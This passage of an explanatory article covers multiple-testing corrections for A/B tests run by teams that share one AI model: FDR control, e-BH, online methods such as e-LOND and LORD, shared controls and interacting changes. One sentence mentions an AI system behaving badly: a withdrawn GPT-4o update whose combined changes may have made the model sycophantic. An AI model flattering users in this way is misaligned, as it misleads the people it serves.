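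Managers can also disagree about which FDR level to use. Johari and colleagues convert each p-value into a q-value, the smallest FDR level at which the procedure would accept that change. The first four changes in the table have BH q-values of 0.016, 0.038, 0.048 and 0.048. A manager who sets the level at 4% accepts the first two, and one who sets it at 5% accepts all four.

Reported improvements need a correction too, because 95% intervals computed only for the winners miss the true effect more than 5% of the time. Johari and colleagues widen the intervals more when the company accepts a smaller share of the changes it tests. If it accepts four changes out of 40, each of the four gets an interval at the level 1 − 4 × 0.05/40, or 99.5%. This makes an ordinary interval about 43% wider.

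### One manager chooses the freeze date

So far the manager has read all the p-values on a date that did not depend on them. Now suppose all 40 teams use always-valid p-values, and she watches every dashboard to decide when to freeze the release. On the day of the freeze, she applies a correction to the p-values on the dashboards.

Johari and colleagues prove that Bonferroni and general BH keep their guarantees whatever stopping rule the manager uses. Because each team's p-value is always valid, a useless change still has at most a 5% chance of a p-value of 0.05 or less on the freeze date, and likewise for every other level. The 40 numbers are therefore ordinary valid p-values. But they may now depend on each other even if the teams share no users, because one team's result can determine which day the manager reads another's. Bonferroni and general BH keep their guarantees under every kind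 of dependence, but ordinary BH does not.

The same principle appears in *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values* (2024), which covers tests that compare the real result with many random reshuffles of the data. The analyst can stop reshuffling at any time if the multiple-testing correction tolerates arbitrary dependence among the p-values, but BH needs extra conditions on the stopping time.

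Johari and colleagues give an example with two teams. Team A's change is useless, and its p-value never moves, as if its test had already ended. Team B's change works, but its p-value is 1 on day 1 and 0 from day 2. The manager freezes the release on day 1 if team A's p-value is at most α/2, and otherwise on day 2. With two tests, the BH thresholds are α/2 and α, which leaves three cases:

- **Team A's p-value is at most α/2** (probability α/2). The manager stops on day 1 and accepts only A's change, so all of her discoveries are false.
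- **It lies between α/2 and α** (probability α/2). She stops on day 2 and accepts both changes, so half of her discoveries are false.
- **It is above α.** She stops on day 2 and accepts only B's change, so none are false.

The FDR is α/2 × 1 + α/2 × ½ = 3α/4. It would have been α/2 on either day if that day had been fixed in advance, so the manager's rule raises it by half. The 2015 preprint gives 3α/2, which would break the 5% limit, but this is twice what the direct calculation gives. The direct calculation also agrees with the preprint's own Theorem 5, which limits the FDR in this example to at most 3α/4. The example shows that the freeze rule can raise the FDR, but not that it can raise it above α.

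A larger example does exceed alpha. Suppose there are ten teams. Six have useless changes and independent p-values that never move. The other four have real improvements, whose p-values drop from 1 to 0 one at a time, on days 1 to 4. The manager starts watching on day 0 and freezes the release as soon as BH accepts any of the six useless changes. With alpha at 5%, BH's k-th threshold is 0.005k. If only one useless change has a small p-value, the outcome depends on that value:

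| Useless change's p-value | Freeze date | Real improvements accepted | Share of discoveries that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.005 | Day 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.005 to 0.010 | Day 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.010 to 0.015 | Day 2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 0.015 to 0.020 | Day 3 | 3 | 1/4 |
| 0.020 to 0.025 | Day 4 | 4 | 1/5 |

For each useless change, each row has probability α/10. Adding the rows for all six useless changes gives an FDR of 6 × α/10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or 1.37α, which is accurate for small α. At α = 5%, the FDR is about 6.7%, slightly less than 1.37 × 5%, because two useless changes sometimes have small p-values at once. On any date fixed in advance, the FDR would be 3%.

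The manager does not have to know that the six changes are useless. She could be waiting for any one of them to qualify because they are her favourite projects. Johari and colleagues warn about rules like this, where someone waits for a discovery within a chosen group of tests. They also show that two common rules are safe when the tests are independent: stopping when a fixed number of changes have been accepted, and stopping when one particular test's p-value reaches a threshold.

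In those results, a rule that never triggers counts as making no errors, so they do not automatically cover a manager who also has a final deadline. In the two-team example, she waits for team A's p-value to reach a threshold but freezes the release on day 2 even if it hasn't. Still, by Theorem 5, the FDR under any freeze rule is at most 3.85α, or about 19%, with 40 independent tests and 36 useless changes.

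### Using e-values instead

A method called e-BH avoids this problem by using e-values. The manager sorts the teams' e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest k for which the k-th e-value is at least m/(αk), where m is the number of tests. She then accepts the k changes with the largest e-values. With 40 tests and α at 5%, a single acceptance requires an e-value of at least 800. If she accepts four changes, each needs an e-value of at least 40/(0.05 × 4) = 200.

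The proof is short and makes no assumption about dependence:

1. Suppose she accepts R changes. Every accepted change has an e-value of at least m/(αR), so 1/R is at most α/m times that e-value.
2. Each useless change she accepts adds 1/R to the false share of her discoveries. The false share is therefore at most α/m times the sum of the e-values of all the useless changes.
3. Each of those e-values averages at most 1, so the FDR is at most αm₀/m.

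Step 3 adds up averages, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are strongly correlated. The corresponding argument for p-values depends on how a small p-value for one change relates to the number of other changes accepted.

The e-values may come from tests that stopped at different times, as long as all the e-processes are valid with respect to one shared record that every stopping decision may depend on (*Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, 2025). Otherwise a stopped value may average more than 1, as it did for the analyst with the raw logs, in which case step 3 fails. Randomised tests on separate users usually meet the condition.

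The manager must also run e-BH on each team's current wealth, not its peak. A peak of $200 is equivalent to an always-valid p-value of 0.005, so running e-BH on peaks is the same as running ordinary BH on those p-values and has the same weakness.

However, current wealth can fall, and a fall in one team's wealth can disqualify another team's change. Suppose the four richest gamblers have $900, $450, $230 and $210, and the rest have less than $20. All four changes qualify. If the fourth gambler drops to $150, the first three would each need $267. The third has only $230, so the manager can accept just two changes, even though nothing has happened in the third team's test.

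She can prevent this by ending each test when its change qualifies and keeping its e-value at that level. The four e-values will then stay at 200 or more, so the changes remain on the list while the other 36 teams continue. She can ship these improvements during the quarter without waiting for the freeze. The published version of *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* stresses that an error guarantee has to cover such early rejections, since researchers look at results at times that depend on the data.

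The table compares what the methods demand of an always-valid test if the manager accepts four changes out of 40:

| Method | Wealth each change needs | What it limits to 5% | Safe for any freeze rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | $20 at the peak | False positives in each test | Yes, for each test alone |
| Bonferroni | $800 at the peak | Chance of any false positive | Yes |
| Ordinary BH | $200 at the peak | FDR, if tests are independent | No |
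| General BH | $856 at the peak | FDR | Yes |
| e-BH | $200 when the test stops | FDR | Yes, with a shared record |

General BH is stricter than Bonferroni here, although its guarantee is weaker. It becomes less strict only when the manager accepts at least five changes. e-BH needs much less wealth than either, but the $200 it needs is still a lot. In the mixture test from the earlier example, with 50,000 users per group, reaching $200 takes a z-score of 3.81, compared with 3.04 for $20.

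All of these corrections need a complete count of the tests, including the ones that failed. Suppose the 34 teams with p-values above 0.05 drop their changes without reporting their results, and the manager sees only the six in the earlier table. If she applies BH with m = 6, the threshold for the sixth p-value is 0.05, so she accepts all six changes, as she would have with no correction.

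## Can teams share an error budget without coordinating?

Teams that don't communicate can share an error budget only if someone divides it among them beforehand. With many teams, the shares become so small that the tests miss most real improvements. Online testing methods waste less of the budget, but they need a shared count of the tests and a shared log of the discoveries. BH and e-BH require more coordination, because one manager must see every team's result.

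### Shares fixed in advance

With the Bonferroni correction, teams don't need to communicate once the company has divided the 5% error budget among them. If 40 teams get equal shares, each can test one change at the 0.125% level. The shares can also be unequal. A team with an important launch could get 2%, which would leave about 0.077% for each of the other 39.

The table shows what happens to a one-sided test that has 80% power at the 5% level:

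| Tests sharing the 5% | Level of each test | Power of each test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 5 | 1% | 56% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 46% |
| 40 | 0.125% | 30% |
| 400 | 0.0125% | 12% |

The last row applies if each of the 40 teams runs ten tests a year. If 40 of the 400 changes work, the teams will find about five of them, compared with 32 if every test used the full 5%. Splitting the budget also raises the threshold for always-valid tests. In the mixture test with 50,000 users per group, a team with a 0.125% share needs a z-score of 4.20, compared with 3.04 at the full 5%.

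Fixed shares can also go to waste when a team cancels its test. The team cannot give its share to another team whose result has just missed significance, because that team would then be choosing its significance level after seeing the data.

### Separate budgets do not add up

A team that runs many tests might prefer to limit the FDR among its own discoveries. But 40 teams that each keep their FDR at 5% can have a much higher combined FDR. *Finite-Sample FDR Control for Greedy Aggregation over Networks* (Pournaderi, 2026) studies networks of sites that each run BH on their own p-values. Sites with no real effects rarely make discoveries, but any they make are false. In one simulation, the FDR of the combined discoveries rose from 14% to 33% as more of these sites joined the network.

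Zrnic, Ramdas and Jordan (2020), in *Asynchronous Online Testing of Multiple Hypotheses*, suggest that a different error measure avoids this problem. The modified FDR, which other statisticians call the marginal FDR, is a ratio of two averages:

mFDR = E[V] / E[max(R, 1)]

Zrnic and colleagues write that if several sequences of tests each keep their modified false discovery rate (FDR) below the same limit, the limit still holds when all their discoveries are pooled afterwards.

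Keeping each team's modified FDR at 5% does not, in general, keep the pooled modified FDR at 5%. Suppose 40 teams each test one change that has no effect, using a 5% significance level. Each team averages 0.05 false discoveries, and max(R, 1), where R is the number of discoveries, is always 1, so its modified FDR is 0.05/1, or 5%. Together, the teams average two false discoveries and have a 12.9% chance of making none, so max(R, 1) averages 2.129 and the pooled modified FDR is 2/2.129, or about 94%.

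The formula counts one discovery for a team that makes none, so 40 separate teams can add up to 40 imaginary discoveries, while the pooled set can add at most one. Pooling works well if every team almost always discovers something. For example, if each team averages four discoveries and has a 10% chance of none, the 40 teams average 160 discoveries, of which at most 0.05 × (160 + 4) = 8.2 are false on average, so the pooled rate is at most 5.1%. The pooled rate stays at or below 5% if each team keeps E[V] at or below 5% of E[R], without counting imaginary discoveries, but a team whose changes are all useless can do that only by never discovering anything.

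The ordinary FDR does allow one safe form of pooling, in which the teams' FDR limits add up to 5%. The pooled FDR is then at most 5%, because adding other teams' discoveries to the total cannot increase the share that are one team's mistakes. If 40 teams split the 5% equally, each would run BH at the 0.125% level.

Pournaderi also gives each site a share of alpha, but lets the sites exchange a little information to recover some power. Each site mixes random p-values with its own and sends a central office only the number that fall in each of many short intervals. The office ranks the intervals by these counts. Each site then estimates its false discoveries from the number of random p-values in the chosen intervals, since the p-value of a useless change is as likely to fall there as a random one. The method takes two rounds of messages and keeps the pooled FDR within its limit at any sample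 size. But it assumes that the p-values of useless changes are independent and exactly uniform. Always-valid p-values are usually too large to be uniform, so the guarantee does not directly apply to them.

### A counter and a log

If every team adds its test to a common list before starting, and everyone can see how many earlier tests succeeded, the company can use online multiple testing. This method handles tests that arrive one after another, even when nobody knows how many more will come.

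Foster and Stine published the earliest method, alpha-investing, in 2008. It updates the company's error budget after each test. Suppose the budget starts at 5 percentage points. A test at the 1% level reduces it by 0.01/0.99, or about 1.01 points, if the result is not significant. If the result is significant, the budget grows by 5 points instead. If the first four results are not significant, 0.96 points remain, too little for a fifth test at the same level. Robertson and colleagues explain that a discovery can add to the budget because it increases the total number of discoveries, which allows more false ones without raising their share. In its original form, alpha-investing limits only the modified FDR.

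A simpler rule sets the level of the t-th test directly:

α_t = α × γ_t × (discoveries so far + 1)

The company fixes the weights γ_t in advance, and they add up to at most 1. One possible choice is γ_t = 1/(t(t + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. With alpha at 5% and no discoveries so far, the tenth test has a level of 0.05/110, or 0.045%, so it needs an e-value of at least 2,200 to count as a discovery. If there have been three discoveries, the level is four times as high, and an e-value of 550 is enough.

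When teams apply this rule to p-values, it is the LOND method of Javanmard and Montanari, which limits the FDR if the tests are independent or, as Zrnic and colleagues prove, positively dependent in a certain sense. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, apply the rule to e-values and call it e-LOND. This version works under any dependence, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose a useless change succeeds, and the log held D discoveries when the company set its level. The log now holds at least D + 1, so this mistake adds at most 1/(D + 1) to the false share.
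2. The change succeeded because its e-value was at least 1/α_t. The mistake therefore adds at most α_t × e-value/(D + 1), which equals α × γ_t × e-value.
3. The e-value averages at most 1, so each useless change adds at most αγ_t on average. Since the weights add up to at most 1, the FDR is at most α.

D cancels out in the second step, so it does not matter how earlier results are related to this one. The upper bound on the false share also holds simultaneously after every test, so a manager can freeze the release whenever she likes, even at the moment that looks best in hindsight. Many online methods guarantee less. *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (Fischer, Xu and Ramdas, 2024) reports that research in this field began with independent p-values and error rates at fixed times.

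The weights matter a great deal. The table gives the e-value that a test needs with the weights above, and with equal weights of 1/40 for a programme of 40 tests:

| Test number | No discoveries, falling weights | Three discoveries, falling weights | No discoveries, equal weights | Three discoveries, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 600 | 150 | 800 | 200 |
| 10 | 2,200 | 550 | 800 | 200 |
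| 20 | 8,400 | 2,100 | 800 | 200 |
| 40 | 32,800 | 8,200 | 800 | 200 |

Equal weights are usually better for a company that knows it will run 40 tests. They are never stricter than fixed shares of alpha, and each discovery makes later tests easier to pass, but they control the FDR instead of the chance of any false positive. Falling weights suit programmes with no planned end. They favour early tests, so it helps to test the most promising changes first. Robertson and colleagues report that a good test order can substantially raise the power of online methods when real effects are not too common.

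### What LORD does differently

Under LOND and e-LOND, a long run of failures makes every later test harder. LORD, another method by Javanmard and Montanari, restarts the sequence of weights after each discovery. In an improved version called LORD++, the level is

α_t = w₀γ_t + (α − w₀)γ_(t−τ₁) + α(γ_(t−τ₂) + γ_(t−τ₃) + …),

where w₀ is the starting budget, at most α, and τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the positions of the discoveries so far. The first discovery earns less than the others because the false share has the same denominator, 1, with one discovery as with none.

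Suppose w₀ is 2.5% and the falling weights apply. If tests 1, 2 and 3 succeeded, the tenth test's level is 0.21%, close to LOND's 0.18%. If tests 3, 6 and 9 succeeded instead, the level is 2.8%, about 15 times LOND's, because LORD restarted the weights after test 9.

The significance levels of all LORD tests so far add up to at most α times the number of discoveries, or α if there are none. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) includes a machine-checked proof of this limit, as part of software that applies such rules to automated research. However, LORD's guarantee for the ordinary FDR requires independent tests.

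Robertson and colleagues simulated streams of 1,000 independent tests with a 5% target. With fixed shares that shrink over time, power was below 20% whatever proportion of the changes worked. LORD++ had much more power unless very few of the changes worked, but it had less than BH, which uses all the results together. Testing every change at the 5% level produced an FDR of 65% when 1% of the changes worked.

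The simulation also included ADDIS, a method that ignores p-values above 0.5 and doubles the rest. ADDIS suits always-valid p-values because they are often close to 1 when a change is useless, and a test that ADDIS ignores uses none of the error budget. The useless changes in the simulation were slightly harmful on average, which also made their p-values large. ADDIS had more power than BH when over 20% of the changes worked. Its FDR guarantee, like LORD's, requires independent tests.

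When tests are not independent, teams that have only p-values can use reshaped LOND, which divides the LOND level for test t by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t. If a team converts an e-value E into the p-value 1/E, the tenth test then needs an e-value of about 1,600 instead of 550 when there have been three discoveries so far. Xu and Ramdas prove that e-LOND makes every discovery that reshaped LOND would make. They also compared e-LOND with a version of LORD that ignores the outcomes of related tests, using 1,000 tests of 200 observations each. The LORD version had more power when each test was related to only a few others, and e-LOND had more once each test was related to roughly the 150 to 250 tests before it.

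### Tests that overlap

The basic online methods assume that one test finishes before the next starts. In a company with 40 teams, many tests run at once, so their outcomes are still unknown when the next team needs its significance level.

Calculating each level from only the finished tests can lead to too many false discoveries. If 40 teams start on the same day, each counts as the first test. With the falling weights, every team gets a level of 2.5%, and if all the changes are useless, the chance of at least one false discovery is 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or 64%. Zrnic and colleagues simulated this method with LORD and 1,000 tests, where about 150 others started while each one ran. The FDR stayed below the 5% target only when at least 40% of the tested changes had real effects, far more than the usual success rate of 10% to 20% on commercial platforms.

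Another shortcut is to assign places in the order in which tests finish. Zrnic and colleagues object that many sequential tests need their level set at the start, because it determines when they stop. Always-valid tests don't have this restriction, but with them the teams end up racing for first place. Suppose 40 teams with useless changes watch their gamblers, and the first team whose gambler reaches $40 claims first place, with its weight of one half. The chance that at least one gambler reaches $40 can again be as high as 64%.

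Zrnic and colleagues give each test a conflict set, which contains all the earlier tests that are still running when it starts. The company counts the levels of those tests as spent but assumes that none of them will succeed. Suppose the tenth test starts when one earlier test has succeeded and two others are still running. Under the e-LOND rule with falling weights, it needs an e-value of 2,200/2 = 1,100. That threshold stays the same even if both running tests later succeed. If the tenth test had started after they succeeded, it would have needed only 550. A conflict set can also include finished tests that used some of the same data.

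In their simulations, which again used 1,000 tests and a 5% target, power fell as tests lasted longer and overlapped more, and as teams ran them in larger batches. With very many simultaneous tests, the method is equivalent to dividing alpha in advance. Teams gain from a common log only if they start at different times. If all 40 teams start on the first day of the quarter, the log is empty for everyone, so with equal weights each team needs an e-value of 800. A manager who applied e-BH at the end would need only 200 from each change if she accepted four.

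The analysis also treats finishing times as fixed, which roughly means that a test's result must be unrelated to how many new tests start while it runs. Zrnic and colleagues consider this reasonable where teams barely coordinate, and they leave the other case to future work. But the assumption does not fit sequential A/B tests well, because teams stop early when their results are strong and continue when they are unclear. The proof of e-LOND does not need this assumption, as long as each team's wealth is valid with respect to the shared record and the team gets its place in the order before it has any data.

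### Always-On Experimentation

In *Always-On Experimentation*, Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues (2026) apply e-LOND to overlapping tests in a single experiment that never has to end. They argue that generative AI makes new treatments so easy to produce that companies need to add and remove them at any time. The platform randomly assigns each arriving user to the control or an active treatment. A new period begins whenever someone adds or removes a treatment, and the platform may then change how much traffic each version gets.

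Each treatment has its own gambler, whose money carries over from one period to the next. The company's part of the procedure has four steps:

1. When a treatment enters, add 1 to the counter and look up the weight for that number.
2. Set the treatment's level to α × weight × (discoveries by the end of the previous period + 1). The level never changes afterwards.
3. After each user, check whether the gambler's wealth has reached 1 divided by that level.
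4. If it has, record a discovery, remove the treatment and stop updating its wealth.

With the falling weights, a treatment that enters tenth, after three discoveries, needs $550, and this amount stays fixed for as long as the treatment runs. A team may remove the treatment earlier for any reason based on past data, but its place in the order can't be reused.

Sandoval and colleagues prove that the FDR stays at or below alpha after every period, even if teams choose new treatments in response to earlier results and stop each test when they like. The proof assumes that the platform randomises properly, gives every active version some traffic and keeps the traffic shares fixed within a period. Decisions to add or remove treatments cannot depend on future data. In the main version, each user takes part in only one period and has an outcome between 0 and 1, such as a click. Users' responses must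 also come from the same distribution throughout, which rules out an effect that fades as the novelty wears off. An appendix covers returning users, but assumes that earlier treatments affect them for only a limited number of periods.

The researchers tested the method on headline experiments that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. They merged each month's tests, an average of 634 treatments, into one experiment with at most ten active treatments, and simulated clicks from the historical click rates. Across 18 months, the method made about 1,900 true discoveries per simulation and kept the FDR below 5%. It found 12% more than a version that used the counter but not the log. Methods that didn't correct for the number of tests had an FDR about ten times as high. A group-sequential method had a lower FDR but made far fewer discoveries.

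The 12% is the most useful figure here, because it measures what teams gain by sharing the log as well as the counter. It may be too high for other companies. The simulation treats each headline's historical click rate as its true rate, so it counts differences due to luck as real effects. This probably makes the simulated effects larger and more common than the real ones, and sharing the log helps more when discoveries are common. The simulation also started a new counter each month. Pooling the months should do little harm with more than 100 discoveries a month, but it could do more in a programme with only one or two.

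In another simulation, Sandoval and colleagues compared their method with a platform trial, a medical trial that tests several drugs against a common control and can add new ones. The platform trial used a version of LOND with O'Brien-Fleming thresholds. Half of the 60 treatments worked, and their method matched the platform trial's power with fewer participants. The effects in these simulations were between 25 and 55 percentage points. Changes to an AI assistant usually have much smaller effects, so the saving may not apply to them.

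### The minimum that teams must agree on

Teams that use e-LOND can keep their data, metrics and stopping dates to themselves. They do not even have to report the results of failed tests, because the counter has already charged for them. But someone has to maintain four things:

- **Registration before data.** Before the first user arrives, the team records the change, the metric, the null hypothesis and the bet it will make. Only data from after registration count.
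- **An order of tests.** Each test gets its number when the team registers it. The number stays the same if the test ends early or the team abandons it.
- **One log of discoveries.** Every team reads the same log when it starts a test, and the log includes only tests that have already succeeded.
- **An owner of the budget.** This person or group chooses alpha and the weights and decides when to start a new counter. The owner also needs the authority to keep unregistered winners out of the model.

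If the owner starts a new counter every quarter with a fresh 5% error budget, the FDR for the year can reach 20%. It will stay near 5% only if most quarters produce several discoveries.

### How teams could game the budget

When teams share a test counter, one team's tests can raise the evidence another team needs. Suppose the prompt team is about to register the tenth test, but the data team first registers ten speculative ones. With falling weights, the prompt team's test becomes number 20, and the e-value it needs (with no discoveries so far) rises from 2,200 to 8,400. The FDR guarantee still holds, but the prompt team loses power and the data team faces no penalty for causing the loss.

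The owner can prevent this by reserving part of the total weight for each team. If each of the 40 teams gets 1/40, a team that wants ten tests has to divide its own 1/40 among them. The teams still share one log, so every team benefits from each discovery. The proof of e-LOND still applies, because it only requires that the owner or team set each weight before the test starts and that all the weights add up to at most 1. The teams no longer need a shared counter, so this is the better choice for a company whose teams compete for launches.

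Splitting one change into many tests can also make later tests easier to pass. Suppose a team has a reliable improvement that it could test as one change or as ten small ones, each of which is sure to succeed. With equal weights of 1/40, the next test needs an e-value of 400 after one discovery and about 73 after ten. The FDR is still at most 5%, but ten of the entries in the log describe the same improvement, and a useless change can now pass more easily. Statistics alone cannot prevent this, so the owner has to decide what counts as a separate change.

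Withholding tests does more damage. If a team tries ten useless variants privately and registers only the best one, along with its data, the registered test's true false-positive rate can be many times its assigned level. A private pilot is harmless if the team collects new data after registering, and it can help by showing which changes to test first. Failing to report a discovery also doesn't raise the FDR of the registered tests, but it leaves other teams with stricter thresholds than necessary.

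Teams may also want to resubmit a failed test. Zrnic and colleagues show that under their rules a team can submit the same p-value again when a higher level becomes available, as long as the company counts it against the error budget as a new test. Their argument covers only decisions based on the fact that the p-value missed its earlier threshold. If a team resubmits only near misses that it knows will pass at the new level, all of them will pass, including those from useless changes. The owner can prevent this by accepting resubmissions only under a rule that ignores how close the first result was.

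## What changes when the tests share users, a control group and a moving baseline?

In most examples so far, each team had its own users and a control that never changed. Teams that work on one AI model usually share users and a control, and the control changes whenever the company accepts another team's work. They may also measure the same people many times and reuse the same offline test questions. Some of these conditions break a single test's false-positive guarantee, while the rest make errors more likely to occur together across tests or change what a test measures.

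| What the teams share | One test's guarantee | False positives across teams | What a result describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, with independent assignment | Holds | Little change | An average over the other changes in testing |
| A control group | Holds | Same average number, but in clusters | No change |
| A model that changes mid-test | Holds if both groups get the change | Restarts add more tests | An average over several versions |
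| Users whom they measure repeatedly | Can fail | Can rise | No change |
| A fixed set of test questions | Fails once old scores shape new candidates | Can rise | Performance on those questions only |

### Overlapping tests on the same users

If every test needed separate users, a large company would soon run out. Bing could have run only about a hundred tests at once, according to *The Critical Challenge of using Large-scale Digital Experiment Platforms for Scientific Discovery* (Abbasi, Somanchi and Kelley, 2024). *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (Tang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2010) describes Google's solution, which sorts a product's settings into layers. Tests can share users only if they are in different layers. Each layer assigns users to groups at random, independently of the other layers, so a user's group in one test doesn't predict her group in a test from another layer.

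When the prompt team and the data team test on the same users in this way, the data team's new model reaches the same share of users in both prompt groups, so it cannot favour either prompt by itself. The prompt test keeps its 5% guarantee, and chance errors in the two tests are almost unrelated. But the prompt test now measures the new prompt's average effect across users of both models, which can differ from its effect for users of either model alone.

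In this invented example, each change helps alone and the pair does harm. The figures are true thumbs-up rates:

| | Current training data | New training data |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 10% | 11% |
| New prompt | 11% | 9% |

If 10% of users get the new training data, the prompt team will measure an average of 10.8% for the new prompt (0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 9) and 10.1% for the old one, a gain of 0.7 points. If 10% of users get the new prompt, the data team will measure the same gain. Both measurements are correct, but if the company ships both changes, the rate will fall from 10% to 9%. If half the users got each change, both tests would measure a loss of 0.5 points and the company would ship neither, although either change alone would have helped.

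The blog post *interaction effects in online experimentation* (2023) gives a more extreme example, in which two changes raise conversions by 5% and 10% when made separately. Together they should raise conversions by about 15.5%, but they cut them by half.

An interaction is the difference between the combined effect of two changes and the sum of their separate effects. Here the sum predicts a rate of 12%, but the rate with both changes is 9%, so the interaction is minus three points. With 100,000 users and 10% in each treatment, only 1,000 users get both changes, but an interaction this large would still be nearly three standard errors from zero. Smaller interactions are hard to detect. Even with equal splits, detecting an interaction takes four times as many users as detecting a separate effect of the same size.

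### How often do changes interact?

Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* (2023) looked for interactions in four major products, each of which runs hundreds of A/B tests a day on millions of users. For one day per product, the analysis checked every pair of running tests, on every metric, to see whether the effect of one test depended on a user's group in the other. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, three products showed no interactions. In the fourth, 1 in 50,000 combinations of a test pair and a metric showed an interaction, and none of those interactions involved two significant effects in opposite directions.

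The analysis could have missed small interactions, such as an effect of 10% in one group and 11% in another. Microsoft argues that such differences rarely matter when the only decision is whether to ship a feature.

Abbasi and colleagues found many more interactions at an e-commerce company. They studied 27 tests over four months, with nearly 1.8 billion user sessions, and compared each with the 50 tests that overlapped with it most. On average, each test interacted significantly with 21.4% of those 50. In 68% of the 27 tests, the ordinary estimate of the effect was positive, but the estimate from a model that accounted for the overlaps was negative or indistinguishable from zero.

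These figures probably overstate the danger. At the 5% level that Abbasi and colleagues used, about 5% of pairs would look significant by chance. They also counted another treatment only if the user encountered it during the session. A change that makes people browse longer affects which treatments they encounter, so the comparison may no longer be fully randomized. Their benchmark was the effect a change would have with no other treatments running, which may not be what a company about to ship several changes needs to know. They accept that the bias may matter little for companies' decisions and worry more about scientists who use the same data. Still, they had far more data than one day's tests provide, and may have detected real interactions that Microsoft's method would miss.

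Neither study establishes how often changes to a single AI model interact. A new ranking of search results and a new page layout can have independent effects, but a system prompt and a reward signal both affect every sentence the model writes. Two changes that each make replies slightly warmer might please users separately but produce flattery together. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update may be an example. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, and the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

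Layers also work less well for training changes. A platform can combine two page features for one user without extra work, but combining two training changes requires training a third model with both. *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (2026) argues that companies should plan overlapping tests of shared components centrally, as one large experiment. It also explains that the classical version of such an experiment rarely has more than four changes because K changes have 2^K − 1 effects and interactions to estimate, which is 15 for four changes and about a trillion for 40.

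*Multi-Experiment Analysis* (2026) argues that most interactions are small and that checking every pair may not be worthwhile, though overlooked interactions can bias estimates and hide the best combination. As a precaution that takes less work, teams sharing a model can build the release with all the accepted changes and test it once against the current version. This test cannot identify the best combination, but it would detect the fall from 10% to 9%.

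If the combined release fails, the teams may disagree about whose change was responsible. In *Fair Effect Attribution in Parallel Online Experiments*, Buchholz, Stein and colleagues (2022) propose using Shapley values to divide the effect among the changes. A Shapley value averages a change's contribution over every possible order of adding the changes. In the example, the new prompt adds one point if it comes first and removes two if it comes second, so its average is minus half a point. The new training data gets the same score, and the two scores add up to the actual loss of one point.

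### One control group for everyone

Suppose 40 teams each test a useless change on 10,000 users of their own. If each team also has its own control group of 10,000, the tests need 800,000 users in total. Sharing one control group of 10,000 reduces the total to 410,000, but makes all 40 results depend on the same control users.

If 10% of users would give a thumbs-up under any version, a control group of 10,000 should produce about 1,000 thumbs-ups. If it produces only 950 by chance, a one-sided 5% test will find a significant improvement in any treatment group with a rate of at least about 10.2%. About a quarter of the changes that have no effect will reach that rate by chance. Almost none would test as significant if the control group had instead produced unusually many thumbs-ups.

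| 40 useless changes, each at the 5% level | Separate control groups | One shared control group |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of false positives | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of no false positives | 13% | 56% |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 50,000 | About 6% |

Each test is as reliable as before, and the chance of at least one false positive falls. But in a bad quarter the company may accept ten useless changes at once, and the teams may take the number of winners as a sign that the programme is going well.

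Bonferroni and e-BH keep their guarantees however the tests depend on each other. Ordinary BH also works for these one-sided comparisons when they are analyzed on a freeze date fixed in advance, because the shared control makes the tests positively dependent. LORD and ADDIS have no such guarantee. Zrnic and colleagues treat a shared control as a case of local dependence. If the control group keeps taking in new users, each test depends on others that ran at about the same time, and its dependence on older tests gradually fades.

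A larger control group reduces the correlation between the results of tests that share it. If it has k times as many users as each treatment group, the correlation between two results is 1/(1 + k). With 60,000 control users, the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.14, and the programme still needs only 460,000 users. The company can also retest its winners against a new control group, which is unlikely to have the same chance error.

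### A control that changes during the test

Suppose the prompt team plans a 14-day test with 10,000 new users per group each day. After day 11, the company merges the data team's change into the model that both groups use. With the rates from the two-by-two example, the new prompt raises the thumbs-up rate by one point for the first 11 days and lowers it by two points for the last three. Its average lead over the whole test is about 0.36 points, or three standard errors. The team is right that the average effect was positive, but shipping the prompt now would lower the thumbs-up rate from 11% to 9%.

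An always-valid p-value does not solve this. If it fell below 5% before the merge, it stays below 5% afterward, but the evidence is about a model the company no longer runs.

The merge is more damaging if only the control group receives it. The prompt team can attach its prompt to the new model, but a team testing a checkpoint would have to train again to include the merged change. Suppose the merged change was a mistake that lowers the thumbs-up rate by one point. A checkpoint that lacks the change and is no better than the old model will then look one point better than the control, and more data will only make this false result look more certain. To avoid this, the company can keep some users on the old control until the test ends. The result will be valid, but it will still apply only to the old model.

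The prompt team has three ways to continue after a merge.

The team can restart the test with new users and reset its accumulated evidence. The new test uses the current baseline, but the team loses 11 days of data, and the restart counts as another test in the company's error budget. If merges come every two weeks and a test needs three, restarting after each merge means no test will finish.

The team can also assign new users at random after the merge and multiply the new evidence by the old. Sandoval and colleagues' always-on design works this way, and they note that it can be adapted to use a different control in each period. If the control changes, the product of the old and new evidence tests the claim that the new prompt improved none of the versions. Rejecting that claim shows that the prompt helped at least one version, which may no longer be in use.

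The last option is to test an average effect across the versions, with weights the team chooses. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) distinguishes the mixture of groups a team wants to know about from the mixture it happened to sample. The groups in the paper are things like languages or types of task, but the same idea applies to periods. If the prompt team weights the two versions equally, each result from the last three days counts about 3.7 times as much as an earlier one, and the estimated effect changes from +0.36 to −0.5 points. The team has to set the weights without looking at the results. Giving the current version all the weight is effectively the same as restarting the test.

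Testing a separate claim for each version would be more informative but would require more data. In a simplified case with J equally important groups, Hait shows that a separate guarantee for every group takes on the order of J times as many observations as one for the average.

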